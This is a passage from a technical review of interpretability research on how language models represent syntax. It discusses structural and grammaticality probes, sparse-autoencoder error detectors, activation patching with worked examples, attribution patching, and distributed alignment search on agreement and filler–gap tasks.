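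The results for individual phenomena are more damaging. Syntactic structure ought to matter most for subject–verb agreement and filler–gap dependencies, but the structural probe's slope is −0.108 for agreement and −0.028 for filler–gap dependencies, with p = 1.0 for both after correction for multiple tests.

Anaphor agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves") is the one exception among BLiMP's phenomena. Its slope is 0.165 for the structural probe (p = 0.019) and 0.173 for the orthogonal one (p = 0.002), while the head-word probe shows no effect. Agarwal and colleagues don't trust this result, because the control probe predicts accuracy on irregular word forms just as well (slope 0.287, p = 0.009), though it should have nothing to do with them. But the control doesn't explain the anaphor result itself, since the structural probe's slope remains significant when the control is added to the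 regression (0.168, p = 0.040). I would call the exception doubtful but not refuted, and the obvious next step would be to repeat the test on new models.

### Recovering the link that matters

A whole-tree score includes many links that are irrelevant to the contrast being tested, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at single "critical edges". In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical edge links "prints" to "aggravate". In a filler–gap sentence, it links the wh-word to the verb that takes it as an object. They used the two agreement paradigms and the two filler–gap paradigms that were hardest for models in the original BLiMP study, and removed items where the standard parse doesn't contain the relevant link. In "have alarmed", for instance, the parse links the subject to "alarmed", although "have" is the word that agrees with it.

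For three of the four paradigms, the two outcomes matched in only 40–60% of items for most models. A match means either that the probe recovered the link and the model chose the right sentence, or that both failed. To interpret this we need to know how often they would match by chance. If the probe succeeds on a fraction a of the items and the model on a fraction b, and the two are unrelated, they match in

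ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of cases. If either fraction is 0.5, this comes to 50% whatever the other one is. If both are 0.8, it is 68%. A match rate of 40–60% is therefore roughly what unrelated outcomes would give on tests this hard, and for a model and probe that both do well it would be worse than chance.

They also compared each model's whole-tree scores on the pairs it got right with its scores on the pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 BLiMP paradigms had at least five models with significantly higher UUAS on the pairs they got right.

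This may be because the probes find information that the models don't use, or miss information that they do use. To choose between "is" and "are", a model needs the grammatical number of one noun, which it could carry to the verb without representing anything like a complete syntax tree. It could also encode the structure in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

I think timing is also part of the explanation. Most of the 32 models read from left to right, so they predict "aggravate" from the words before it. But the probe reads the link partly from the vector at "aggravate", which the model computes only after receiving the verb as input. A model could therefore assign a higher probability to the wrong verb, yet link the right one to its subject correctly when given it. Hewitt's examples with the wrong verb form suggest that something like this can happen, at least in BERT.

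Agarwal and colleagues ran no interventions, and remark that without a correlation there was nothing to investigate causally. I don't think this follows. If all 32 models relied on the same tree information and all had enough of it, their accuracy would vary for other reasons, such as how well they handle rare verbs. There would then be no correlation across models, even though removing the information would sharply reduce every model's accuracy.

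### A direction for grammaticality

A probe can also look for something much simpler than a tree, namely whether the sentence is grammatical. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did this in 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They used a mass-mean probe, which is about as simple as a probe can be. It takes the average vector for grammatical sentences and subtracts the average vector for ungrammatical ones:

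θ = μ_grammatical − μ_ungrammatical

The probe classifies a new sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ · x > 0. Li and Kim took the vectors from the last layer, usually at the final punctuation mark. They first subtracted the token's average vector so that the probe couldn't rely on the token's identity. They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points.

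They first fitted the probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. It succeeded on 13.4% of the 67 datasets in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% in the largest, Qwen3-14B. They then fitted probes to one BLiMP dataset at a time and tested each on 40 datasets. Most of the successes carried over to other phenomena, so a probe fitted to NPI sentences, for example, might also work on agreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes succeeded in 94.4% of combinations at the end of the sentence. Accuracy was still 6.6 points higher on average when the fitted and tested phenomena were the same.

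These success rates overstate the signal's strength. A probe counts as successful if its accuracy is 5 points above chance, or about 55%. In the five models with the strongest signals, average accuracy on English was 66.6%. There is a direction that generalises widely, but it is fairly unreliable on individual sentences.

Li and Kim also tested whether the probes were detecting something else that goes along with grammaticality:

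- **Probability.** They fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probes had been tracking probability, this should have ruined them, but the largest drop in accuracy for any model was 3.2 points.
- **Plausibility, truth and similar properties.** Grammaticality probes succeeded on only 11.2% of datasets that contrast these properties, compared with 55.9% of combinations of grammatical datasets.
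- **General acceptability.** They took the direction φ for such a property and removed it from θ, using θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / φ·φ)φ. The probes worked about as well as before. When φ was instead an average of other grammaticality directions, they dropped to chance.

Li and Kim also tested the same five models' English probes on five other languages. The success rate fell only slightly in the Llama models but sharply in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

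The probe misses some types of contrast across models, and even in Qwen3-14B it fails on 4 of the 67 BLiMP datasets. Li and Kim have no explanation. The models may not separate these sentences internally, or may separate them along a direction the probe can't find. Comparing probabilities works better than the probe on some datasets and worse on others, so a failed probe doesn't show that a model lacks the distinction.

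In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by a different method. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg, damaged copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a logistic classifier to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies. Although few real grammatical errors look like this, the classifier did better than sentence probability on BLiMP, on SyntaxGym and on CoLA, a collection of acceptability judgments. It did worse than probability at picking out implausible sentences, which is desirable in a probe for grammar.

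Wang and colleagues also tried to narrow the signal down to a few neurons. A probe that used only 0.01% of them, or about ten, still worked well on BLiMP. Probes on randomly chosen neurons also did better than expected, though they fell further behind as the sets got smaller. When a signal is spread over much of the network, many small sets of neurons will contain some of it, so finding one such set doesn't mean that the grammatical computation happens there.

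Li and Kim find no grammaticality signal at the token just before an error and a clear one from the error onward. This is expected, since the sentence is still grammatical until the error. But it means that the grammaticality direction can't be the reason a model ranks "is" above "are". At most, it could affect the words that come afterwards.

### Hardy and Padó's search for violation detectors

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for parts of a model that respond to an error and make the sentence less probable. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation as a small number of active features. They subtracted each feature's average activation on grammatical BLiMP sentences from its average on the ungrammatical partners, and took the features with the largest differences as candidate error detectors.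 They then set these features to zero and measured the change in each sentence's log probability, using an equal number of randomly chosen features as a control.

They reasoned that real detectors should meet three criteria at the same layer. The table totals their results over six models (GPT-2, three Gemma models and two Qwen models) and BLiMP's 13 phenomena, which makes 78 combinations. A combination passes if it meets the criterion in at least one tested layer.

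| Criterion | Effect of removing the features | Passes (of 78) | Also passes the significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Ungrammatical sentences become more probable | 61 | 59 |
| F2 | Grammatical sentences hardly change | 19 | 12 |
| F3 | Ungrammatical sentences benefit more than grammatical ones | 30 | 15 |
| All three | | 4 | 1 |

F1 is the easiest to meet because it doesn't require the features to be specific to errors. Any feature that is more active in odd sentences and lowers the probability of what follows could pass. Such features fail F2. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the candidates raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263, but also raised it for grammatical ones by 0.229. These features seem to have much more to do with general fluency than with agreement. Using only the best candidate didn't help much, so a few bad choices in the set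 don't fully explain the problem.

F3 is harder to interpret because Hardy and Padó's calculation doesn't quite match their description. They subtract the log probability of the grammatical sentence after ablation from that of the ungrammatical one, and require the average difference to be positive and higher than in the control. The result therefore depends on how far apart the log probabilities were before ablation. For determiner–noun agreement in GPT-2, ablation raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and of grammatical ones by only 0.046, which is the kind of selective effect they were looking for. It still failed F3 because the grammatical sentences remained more probable. NPI licensing passed with a value of 3.90, but the random control had 3.82. I would therefore put more weight on the failures of F2.

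Hardy and Padó suggest that their score may pick the wrong features, that the SAEs may have merged the right ones into others, or that detection may be spread over several layers. The model also reads left to right, so a detector can't respond to an error before it occurs and can only lower the probability of later words. In "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", it can affect only "Kayla" and the full stop.

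I think this negative result is compatible with Li and Kim's. Li and Kim show that an observer can recover grammaticality from a direction that combines all the coordinates of a vector, while Hardy and Padó show that removing a few individual features doesn't selectively undo the penalty for errors. Both can be true if the information is spread over many features that also do other things, or if the model makes little use of it. They come closest to disagreeing over generality, because Hardy and Padó found no features that all the phenomena consistently share, while Li and Kim's direction works across most of them. But a direction with an accuracy of about 67% could easily be the sum of many weak, partly overlapping signals. To test this directly, someone could remove Li and Kim's direction from the activations and apply Hardy and Padó's criteria to the result.

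### Erasing what a probe finds

Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed a general version of that test in 2021 under the name amnesic probing. They train a linear probe for a property, remove from the activations whatever the probe relies on, and check whether the model's predictions get worse. If w is the probe's direction and h an activation, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)w

This is the same subtraction Li and Kim applied to their probe, but here it changes the model's own activations. Another probe can often still find the property along a different direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe can. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much of the damage comes just from deleting part of the vector. Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT and found no correlation between how well a probe could recover a property and how much BERT's predictions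 depended on it.

Karim Lasri and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to study grammatical number in BERT. They chose subject–verb agreement as the task because a model can't do it reliably without using number. When they removed the linear encoding of number, BERT got worse at agreement, which shows that it relies on that encoding. They also found that BERT encodes number differently on nouns and on verbs, and they identified the layers where information about number passes from a noun to its verb. A probe trained only on nouns could therefore miss the encoding BERT uses on verbs.

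A weakness of erasure is that the only predicted effect is worse performance, which many kinds of damage would cause. Changing the property to its opposite is a stricter test. If a direction encodes grammatical number, switching it from singular to plural should make the model give "are" a higher probability than "is", and random damage is unlikely to do this consistently. In 2021, Mycal Tucker and colleagues tried a related approach, using a syntactic probe to guide edits to a model's vectors. Agarwal and colleagues report that the edits could change the model's behaviour in predictable ways, but that the effects were not robust across models or probes.

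## Locating components by swapping and removing activations

Researchers can use activation patching to make a model treat a singular subject as plural without training a probe. They can also find where in the network the subject's number affects the choice of verb by patching one activation at a time.

### One patch, step by step

Take "The guard near the doctors" as the base and "The guards near the doctors" as the source. To test one attention head at the last word, researchers go through four steps:

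1. Run the model on the source and store the head's output at "doctors".
2. Run the model on the base and record the probabilities of "is" and "are".
3. Run the base again, but overwrite the head's output at "doctors" with the stored value and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the new probabilities with those from step 2.

They repeat this for every other head and position, average the effects over many pairs, and plot them as a grid. If overwriting a head's output moves probability from "is" to "are", that output contains information about the subject's number that affects the prediction. What the two sentences share, such as the need for a verb, stays the same. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the method therefore finds only components that deal with the difference between the two inputs.

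The same steps work for the whole residual stream at one position. In this invented grid, 0 means that the patch has no effect and 1 means that the model responds as if it had received the source:

| Patch applied | The | guard(s) | near | the | doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 4 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.02 |
| After layer 8 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.14 |
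| After layer 12 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.92 |
| After layer 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Some of these values would be the same in any left-to-right transformer. Before the first layer, the sentences differ only at the subject, so replacing that vector turns the base into the source. After the last layer, the model predicts from the final vector alone, so replacing it replaces the prediction. The first "The" comes before the subject, so its activations are the same in both runs. The middle layers are more informative because they show grammatical number moving from the subject to the last word between layers 8 and 12. The attention heads in those layers are the obvious ones to patch next. Kumon and Yanaka found this pattern for filler–gap sentences in Pythia-1B. There, the effect at the last word rises sharply around layer 7, and the heads with the largest effects are in layers 7 and 9.

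### Measuring the effect

Suppose the runs for one head give these probabilities (again invented). The last column shows each run's agreement gap, log [p(is) / p(are)].

| Run | p(is) | p(are) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.39 |
| Source | 0.01 | 0.08 | −2.08 |
| Base, head's output copied from the source | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.69 |
| Base, head's output set to its average | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

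The log-odds effect, the measure used in CausalGym, is the gap before the patch minus the gap after it. With p\* for the probabilities under the patch, this is

log-odds effect = log { [p(is | base) / p(are | base)] × [p\*(are | base) / p\*(is | base)] }

Here it is log(4 × 2), or 2.08. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the effect as a fraction of the difference between the two unpatched runs:

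normalised recovery = (patched gap − base gap) / (source gap − base gap)

In the example this is (−0.69 − 1.39) / (−2.08 − 1.39) = 0.60. Sufficiency, as Yao and colleagues define it, is the same fraction, except that they average the gaps over all pairs before dividing. Their definition of necessity uses the last row of the table. For a component C,

sufficiency(C) = (G_b − G_patched) / (G_b − G_s)
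necessity(C) = (G_b − G_ablated) / G_b

so the head has a sufficiency of 60% and a necessity of (1.39 − 0.69) / 1.39 = 50%.

The two percentages are on different scales, since 100% necessity means the preference is gone and 100% sufficiency means it has fully reversed. A patch that only removed the preference would leave a gap of 0 and still score 1.39 / 3.47 = 40% for sufficiency. On the main template used by Yao and colleagues, the base and source gaps are equal and opposite, so removing the preference would score 50%, and only a score above 50% means the model now favours the other verb on average.

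### When necessity and sufficiency disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement with logic gates. Imagine two heads, A and B, that feed a neuron which makes plural verbs more likely. If the neuron needs input from both heads, copying A's plural output into a singular sentence has no effect, because B's output is still singular. But removing A's output when the sentence is plural switches the neuron off, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If input from either head is enough, copying A's plural output switches the neuron on, while removing A's output has no effect because B still provides the input.

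B is redundant in the second case even without an intervention, whereas other components compensate only after one. Researchers have found "backup" heads that contribute little in a normal run but much more once another head is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda report that in a study by McGrath and colleagues, this compensation made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that normally adds 2 to the gap would seem to add only 0.6. Low necessity is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, and it helps to ablate likely substitutes together.

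The effect of a patch also depends on its layer, because an activation copied from a late layer already contains what earlier layers computed from the source. In a toy example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Patching the neuron alone restores "Prize" but patching the head alone doesn't, even though removing either one breaks the completion. Selecting components for high sufficiency can therefore identify one stage of a process and miss the stages before it.

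Some components also work against the correct answer. Yao and colleagues found that ablating five neurons together in Pythia-1B increases the agreement gap by about 25%. A proposed circuit that leaves out such components can appear to account for the whole behaviour when it contains only some of the helpful components. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

### Choices that change the map

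Zero ablation replaces an activation with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and it can be close to one of the values under test. One neuron that Yao and colleagues studied averages −0.11 on singular nouns and 3.55 on plural ones. Setting it to 0 would hardly affect a singular sentence but would make a plural one look singular. Setting it to the average over a balanced dataset, about 1.72, removes the distinction for both. On an unbalanced dataset, the average would be closer to the value for whichever form is more common. Even the balanced average lies between the two usual values, so later layers may rarely receive it in normal use. A value copied from a real source sentence avoids this problem.

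When no matching sentence is available, some researchers corrupt the input by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words. For factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high. They also studied sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where GPT-2 Small should predict "Mary". Three heads that copy the right name normally give it 58% of their attention. Swapping the names exchanges their roles but leaves this pattern intact. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. The noise seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information, which is a good reason to use minimal pairs.

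The components that patching finds also depend on which words differ between the paired sentences. Patching found only one of the three name-copying heads when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary". For agreement, a pair that differs in the subject should likewise reveal components that carry the subject's number, and a pair that differs in "doctors" should reveal those that respond to the distractor.

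Patching the residual stream has a large effect because it replaces everything the model has computed at a position so far, but it can't show which head or MLP block produced the relevant part. Kumon and Yanaka point out that two constructions could have similar residual-stream maps while relying on different heads. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller components.

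The effects of patching components separately don't always add up to the effect of patching them together. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers, and the largest effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed effects of patching the same layers one at a time. A strong result for a group therefore doesn't imply that any one layer in it is important.

Gidi and colleagues use two measures of a patch's effect, the change in the target word's logit and the recovery of the contrast between two verb forms. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two words' logits equals the difference between their log probabilities. If a patch raises the logits of "is" and "are" by 1 each, the target logit rises by 1 but the contrast stays the same, which is the right result if the question is about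 agreement. Gidi and colleagues still need the target logit for languages such as Chinese, where the verb doesn't change form with the subject, so there are no two forms to contrast.

The contrast can also mislead when the base model gives one verb a much higher probability than the other. A patch that damages the model will often shrink this gap, which looks like partial success. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest also checking each verb separately.

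Plain probabilities are harder to interpret. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities can also make it hard to detect components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching a head known to work against the right name lowered it by 0.022, just short of their cut-off for detection, although they did detect the head using the logit difference.

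### Ranking components with gradients

Pythia-1B has 16 layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, or 131,072 in all. Yao and colleagues report that one necessity or sufficiency test takes one to two seconds. At that rate, testing every neuron at a single word position would take 1.5 to 3 days. A gradient method ranked all the neurons in about 40 seconds.

Attribution patching, the simplest such method, uses the gradient of the output measure M, which shows how fast M changes as each activation changes slightly. The estimated effect of a patch is

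estimate = (source activation − base activation) · gradient of M at the base activation

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, give an estimate for every component at once.

The formula assumes that M changes at a constant rate between the base value and the source value. Suppose a head feeds a later neuron whose output is max(0, x), and M rises by 1 for each unit of output. On the base x is −1, and with the head's source value it is 2. The true effect is 2, but the estimate is 0 because a small change in x at −1 doesn't affect the neuron's output. If base and source are exchanged, the true effect is −2 and the estimate is −3.

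Here the error comes from a neuron after the patched head. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that this is the usual situation. Writing δ for the difference between the two activations and H for the matrix of second derivatives of M, they approximate the error as

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Dividing the size of this term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can then correct only the unreliable estimates, and each correction takes about three times as long as a backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the correction that divides the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. When Zhang and Wang tried to correct the estimates using only the curvature of the patched neuron, the errors exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

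*AtP* (2024) describes two cases in which attribution patching misses important components. In the first, an attention weight is so close to its limit that small changes hardly affect it. In the second, a component has large positive and negative effects that cancel out in the gradient.

Relevance patching deals with the problem by simplifying the backward pass. It treats attention weights, normalisation factors and how strongly each neuron is switched on as constants, so the rest of the calculation is close to linear. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching and relevance patching with real activation patching on 100 John-and-Mary pairs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

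Even with a correlation of 0.956, the ranking can be wrong about individual components, and implementation details can change it. When Yao and colleagues let the gradient pass through other MLP blocks, which their main method prevents, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed in the top 50, but only 356 of the top 1,024 stayed in the top 1,024. They use the ranking to generate hypotheses, then test the highest-ranked neurons by patching and ablation.

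This check removes false candidates but can't recover a component that the gradient ranked too low. *AtP* proposes patching random groups of the low-ranked components as well, which puts a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

### Finding which component feeds which

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component. If patching head A changes the verb, A may affect the output directly or through a later head B. Path patching separates these possibilities by letting the change reach only one chosen receiver. In the procedure of *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), researchers

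1. run the base with A's output copied from the source and all other heads held at their base values, and record what B would now compute;
2. run the base again with only B changed, to the recorded value, and measure the effect on the output.

The result is the part of A's influence that reaches the output through B without passing through another head on the way to B. To measure A's direct effect, researchers use the end of the residual stream as the receiver instead of B. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises this into a method for stating and testing claims about where a behaviour is located.

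Yao and colleagues use a related method to find out which head a neuron's information goes through. They patch the neuron, then patch it again while preventing the change from passing through a particular head:

effect routed through head = sufficiency(neuron) − sufficiency(neuron, with head blocked)

If a neuron's sufficiency is 10% normally and 3% with the head blocked, 7 percentage points depend on that head. The effect behind the remaining 3 points must reach the output another way. Compensation can distort these figures too, since a second head may carry more of the information when the first is blocked.

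### Finlayson and colleagues on agreement

An early application of these methods to agreement in transformers was Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They tested five sizes of GPT-2, including a compressed version, along with Transformer-XL and XLNet, and sampled 300 sentence openings for each of six structures:

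| Structure | Example | Subject next to verb? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | Yes |
| Inside a relative clause | The friend (that) the lawyers like | Yes |
| One adverb | The kids gently admire | No |
| Two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | No |
| Prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | No |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer (that) the parents love confuses | No |

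For each opening they computed y, the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. They then changed the subject's number and measured the total effect, which is y after the change divided by y before it, minus 1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they did the same calculation but kept the original sentence and set only that neuron to the value it would have had after the change. In the invented example above, y is 0.25 before the patch and 2 after it, so the indirect effect is 7.

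Because this measure doesn't use logarithms, a few very confident predictions can dominate the average. For example, ratios of 10 and 10,000 average about 5,000, but averaging their logarithms and converting back to a ratio gives about 316. This makes the total effects, which ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 when subject and verb were adjacent, hard to compare with later results.

Finlayson and colleagues averaged the indirect effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer. In GPT-2, when the verb directly followed its subject, the effects kept increasing towards the last layers. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, while XLNet showed one pattern for all structures, with effects near zero in the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues conclude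 that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL use two distinct agreement mechanisms and XLNet uses one. They suggest that XLNet differs because its training presents words in many orders.

Whether a word separates the subject from the verb may explain part of this contrast. In "The athlete confuses", the model predicts the verb from the subject's position, so a neuron there can affect the verb even in the last layer. In "The kids gently admire", the model predicts the verb from "gently", and a last-layer neuron at "kids" has no effect because no later attention head can carry its output to that position. The effect of intervening at the subject must therefore fall to zero in the last layer of such sentences, whichever components the model uses. This could also explain the XLNet result, since XLNet predicts each word from a separate placeholder and information about the subject always has to move there.

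The results for attention heads depended on the type of intervention. In GPT-2 Small, replacing heads' activations with those from the sentence with the changed subject produced no consistent pattern. Setting them to zero produced a consistent one, in which a head in the first layer always stood out. But that head always attended to the second word of the prompt, so zeroing it may have removed information about the word itself rather than anything specific to agreement.

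Yao and colleagues later revised the finding about heads by patching the heads' outputs at the position that predicts the verb. In seven of ten training runs of Pythia-410M, a single head had necessity and sufficiency both above 50% at the end of training. A head may attend equally to "guard" and "guards" but copy different information from them, so intervening on its attention weights alone would not reveal its role.

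The claim of two mechanisms has held up only in part. Yao and colleagues identified a circuit in Pythia-1B using sentences with a prepositional phrase. Its sufficiency is 83% on those sentences and 78% on openings like "The guard", where the verb comes right after the subject, so at least in this model the two cases share most of the components that matter. Sufficiency falls to 42% when an adverb comes just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The part of the circuit that selects the verb form may therefore depend on the kind of word the model predicts from, as well as on whether the subject is next to the verb.

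## Searching for directions and sparse features

Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole residual-stream vector, a head's output or a single neuron. The results are easy to interpret if the model stores a grammatical feature in one of these places, but training doesn't force it to. A model could encode "plural" as a pattern across hundreds of units that each also help encode other features. Swapping one unit would then transfer only a small part of the information about grammatical number, and swapping the whole vector wouldn't show which part of it mattered.

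*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case in GPT-2 Small. In the John-and-Mary sentences, the model has to register whether the repeated name, John, came first or second, and it does so mainly in layer 8 (counting from 0). When the researchers changed this information in any single attention head of that layer, none of the model's predictions switched to the other name. Changing it in the two most important heads together switched fewer than 20%, and changing it in the layer's whole attention output switched about 48%. A search for one decisive head would therefore have found nothing by this measure, though single heads may still contribute, since a switched prediction is a strict criterion.

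### Swapping along a direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for a direction in activation space instead of a single unit. Let b and s be the vectors that the model computes at the same place for the base and source inputs, and let a be a vector of length 1. The product b·a measures how far b extends along a, so b splits into a part along a and a part at right angles to it:

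b = (b·a)a + [b − (b·a)a]

To give the base the source's value along a and leave everything else alone, replace b·a with s·a in the first part:

b′ = (s·a)a + b − (b·a)a = b + ((s − b)·a)a

Here is an invented example with two units. The base vector, from a singular sentence, is (2, 1), the source vector, from a plural one, is (1, 8), and a is (0.6, 0.8). Then (s − b)·a = (−1)(0.6) + (7)(0.8) = 5, and the new vector is (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). Suppose that the model encodes number along a and some other feature along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to it:

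| Vector | Number | Other feature |
|---|---|---|
| Base (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Source (1, 8) | 7 | −4 |
| After swapping along a (5, 5) | 7 | 1 |
| After swapping only the first unit (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| After swapping only the second unit (2, 8) | 7.6 | −3.2 |

Swapping the first unit makes the vector slightly more singular instead of plural. Swapping the second makes it plural but also transfers most of the other feature. Only swapping along a changes number without changing the other feature. If a were (1, 0), the formula would copy only the first unit, so patching a single neuron is a special case of this operation.

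DAS finds a by training. It starts from a random direction, keeps the model's own weights fixed, and adjusts a to minimise

−Σ log p\*(y_s | b, s)

where y_s is the correct next word for the source, p\* is the probability under the swap, and b and s here stand for the two inputs. With "The guard near the doctors" as the base and "The guards near the doctors" as the source, this means making "are" as likely as possible. The objective rewards any increase in "are", even beyond the probability it has after the source sentence itself. A large effect therefore doesn't mean that the patched model behaves as it would on the source.

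### How DAS compares with simpler methods

In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues compared DAS with six other ways of choosing a. They trained on 400 examples per task and tested on 100 others, separately for each layer and each part of the sentence. For each layer they took the part of the sentence with the largest log-odds effect, then averaged over layers and over the 29 tasks. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

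| Method | How it chooses the direction | Log-odds effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Trains it to change the prediction | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | Trains it to tell the two kinds of sentence apart | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts one kind's average vector from the other's | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | Finds two clusters without labels and subtracts their centres | 2.13 | 1.85 |
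| Principal component | Takes the direction of greatest variation | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant | Adjusts the difference in means for how units vary together | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random | | 0.03 | 0.04 |

An effect of 3.66 changes the odds by a factor of about 39, and an effect of 10.74 changes them by a factor of about 46,000. DAS has the largest effect in all nine models tested, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

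Selectivity corrects for the flexibility of the method. Arora and colleagues repeated each task with arbitrary next words, for instance replacing "he" and "she" with "dog" and "give". No model has learned to predict "dog" after a man's name and "give" after a woman's, so any effect on these words must come from the method. Selectivity is the effect on the real words minus the effect on the arbitrary ones.

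On Pythia-1B, the correction removes more than two thirds of DAS's score. Where DAS works best on the real words, its average effect on "dog" and "give" must therefore be at least 10.74 − 3.34 = 7.4, about twice a probe's effect on the real task. From 160 million parameters up, linear probes are more selective than DAS, and in the three largest models so is the difference in means. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because Arora and colleagues report the better of two versions for those same sizes. The control also favors them, because a probe is trained without the next words and so learns the same direction whichever words they are.

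Geometry explains how DAS can succeed on arbitrary words. The swap adds a multiple of a to the base vector, and the size of the multiple depends on how much b and s differ along a. The vector a can therefore combine two unrelated directions, one that separates men's names from women's and another that raises "dog" relative to "give". The first makes the multiple large, and the second makes it change the prediction. DAS can do this even in a model with random weights, and Arora and colleagues found effects in Pythia-1B before any training.

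### Learning in stages

Arora and colleagues also applied DAS to saved checkpoints of Pythia-1B to see when the model learns two of the harder constructions. In the negative polarity task, "[No/The] athlete that loved the ministers has landed" continues with "any" if the first word is "No" and "some" if it is "The". In the fully trained model, information about negation moves from the first word to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones, where the model uses it to predict "any".

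These stops appeared one after another. At training step 1,000 of 143,000, the effect was at the first word and at "landed". By step 2,000, "has" had become important in the middle layers, and by step 3,000, "that" had too.

The filler–gap task took longer to learn. After "My friend reported [that/who] the uncle forged the painting with the help of", the right continuation is "him" for "that" and a full stop for "who". At step 2,000, swaps had an effect at "that" or "who", at the following "the" and at the last word. Swaps at the verb "forged" had an effect only after step 10,000. In both tasks, the model seems to first send the information more or less directly to the last word, then add intermediate steps.

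Arora and colleagues conclude that models learn these mechanisms in discrete stages, not gradually. But their checkpoints were a thousand or more steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would also look abrupt. Kumon and Yanaka patched whole activations in filler–gap sentences and found that the effects kept growing from one checkpoint to the next. The two results are compatible if the route changes in stages while the amount of information it carries grows steadily. The route is probably not an artefact of DAS, since probes and DAS largely identified the same words as important in each layer.

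### New words and new templates

A direction has one adjustable number per unit, and the larger models have more units than there are training examples. DAS could therefore easily fit peculiarities of the training sentences. Kumon and Yanaka tested for this in Pythia-1B with seven filler–gap constructions. They trained each direction on six constructions and applied it to the seventh, first with the training vocabulary and then on their test set, which has new words and a new template.

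The DAS directions largely failed on the second set, while patching whole activations gave much the same map on both sets. Even with familiar words, DAS found too little effect in the early and middle attention layers, so someone relying on it would place the mechanism too late in the network. Directions trained on single heads came closer to the patching results.

Kumon and Yanaka ran each experiment once and show these comparisons as heat maps, without summary statistics. Other learning rates and training lengths gave largely the same results, so poor tuning of DAS is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison favours patching, which copies the entire activation and so doesn't depend on finding the right direction. These particular directions were too narrow, but the result doesn't rule out a general one, which more varied training sentences might well reveal. Because the words and the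 template changed together, it is also unclear which change caused the directions to fail.

### Can a swap work along a direction the model doesn't use?

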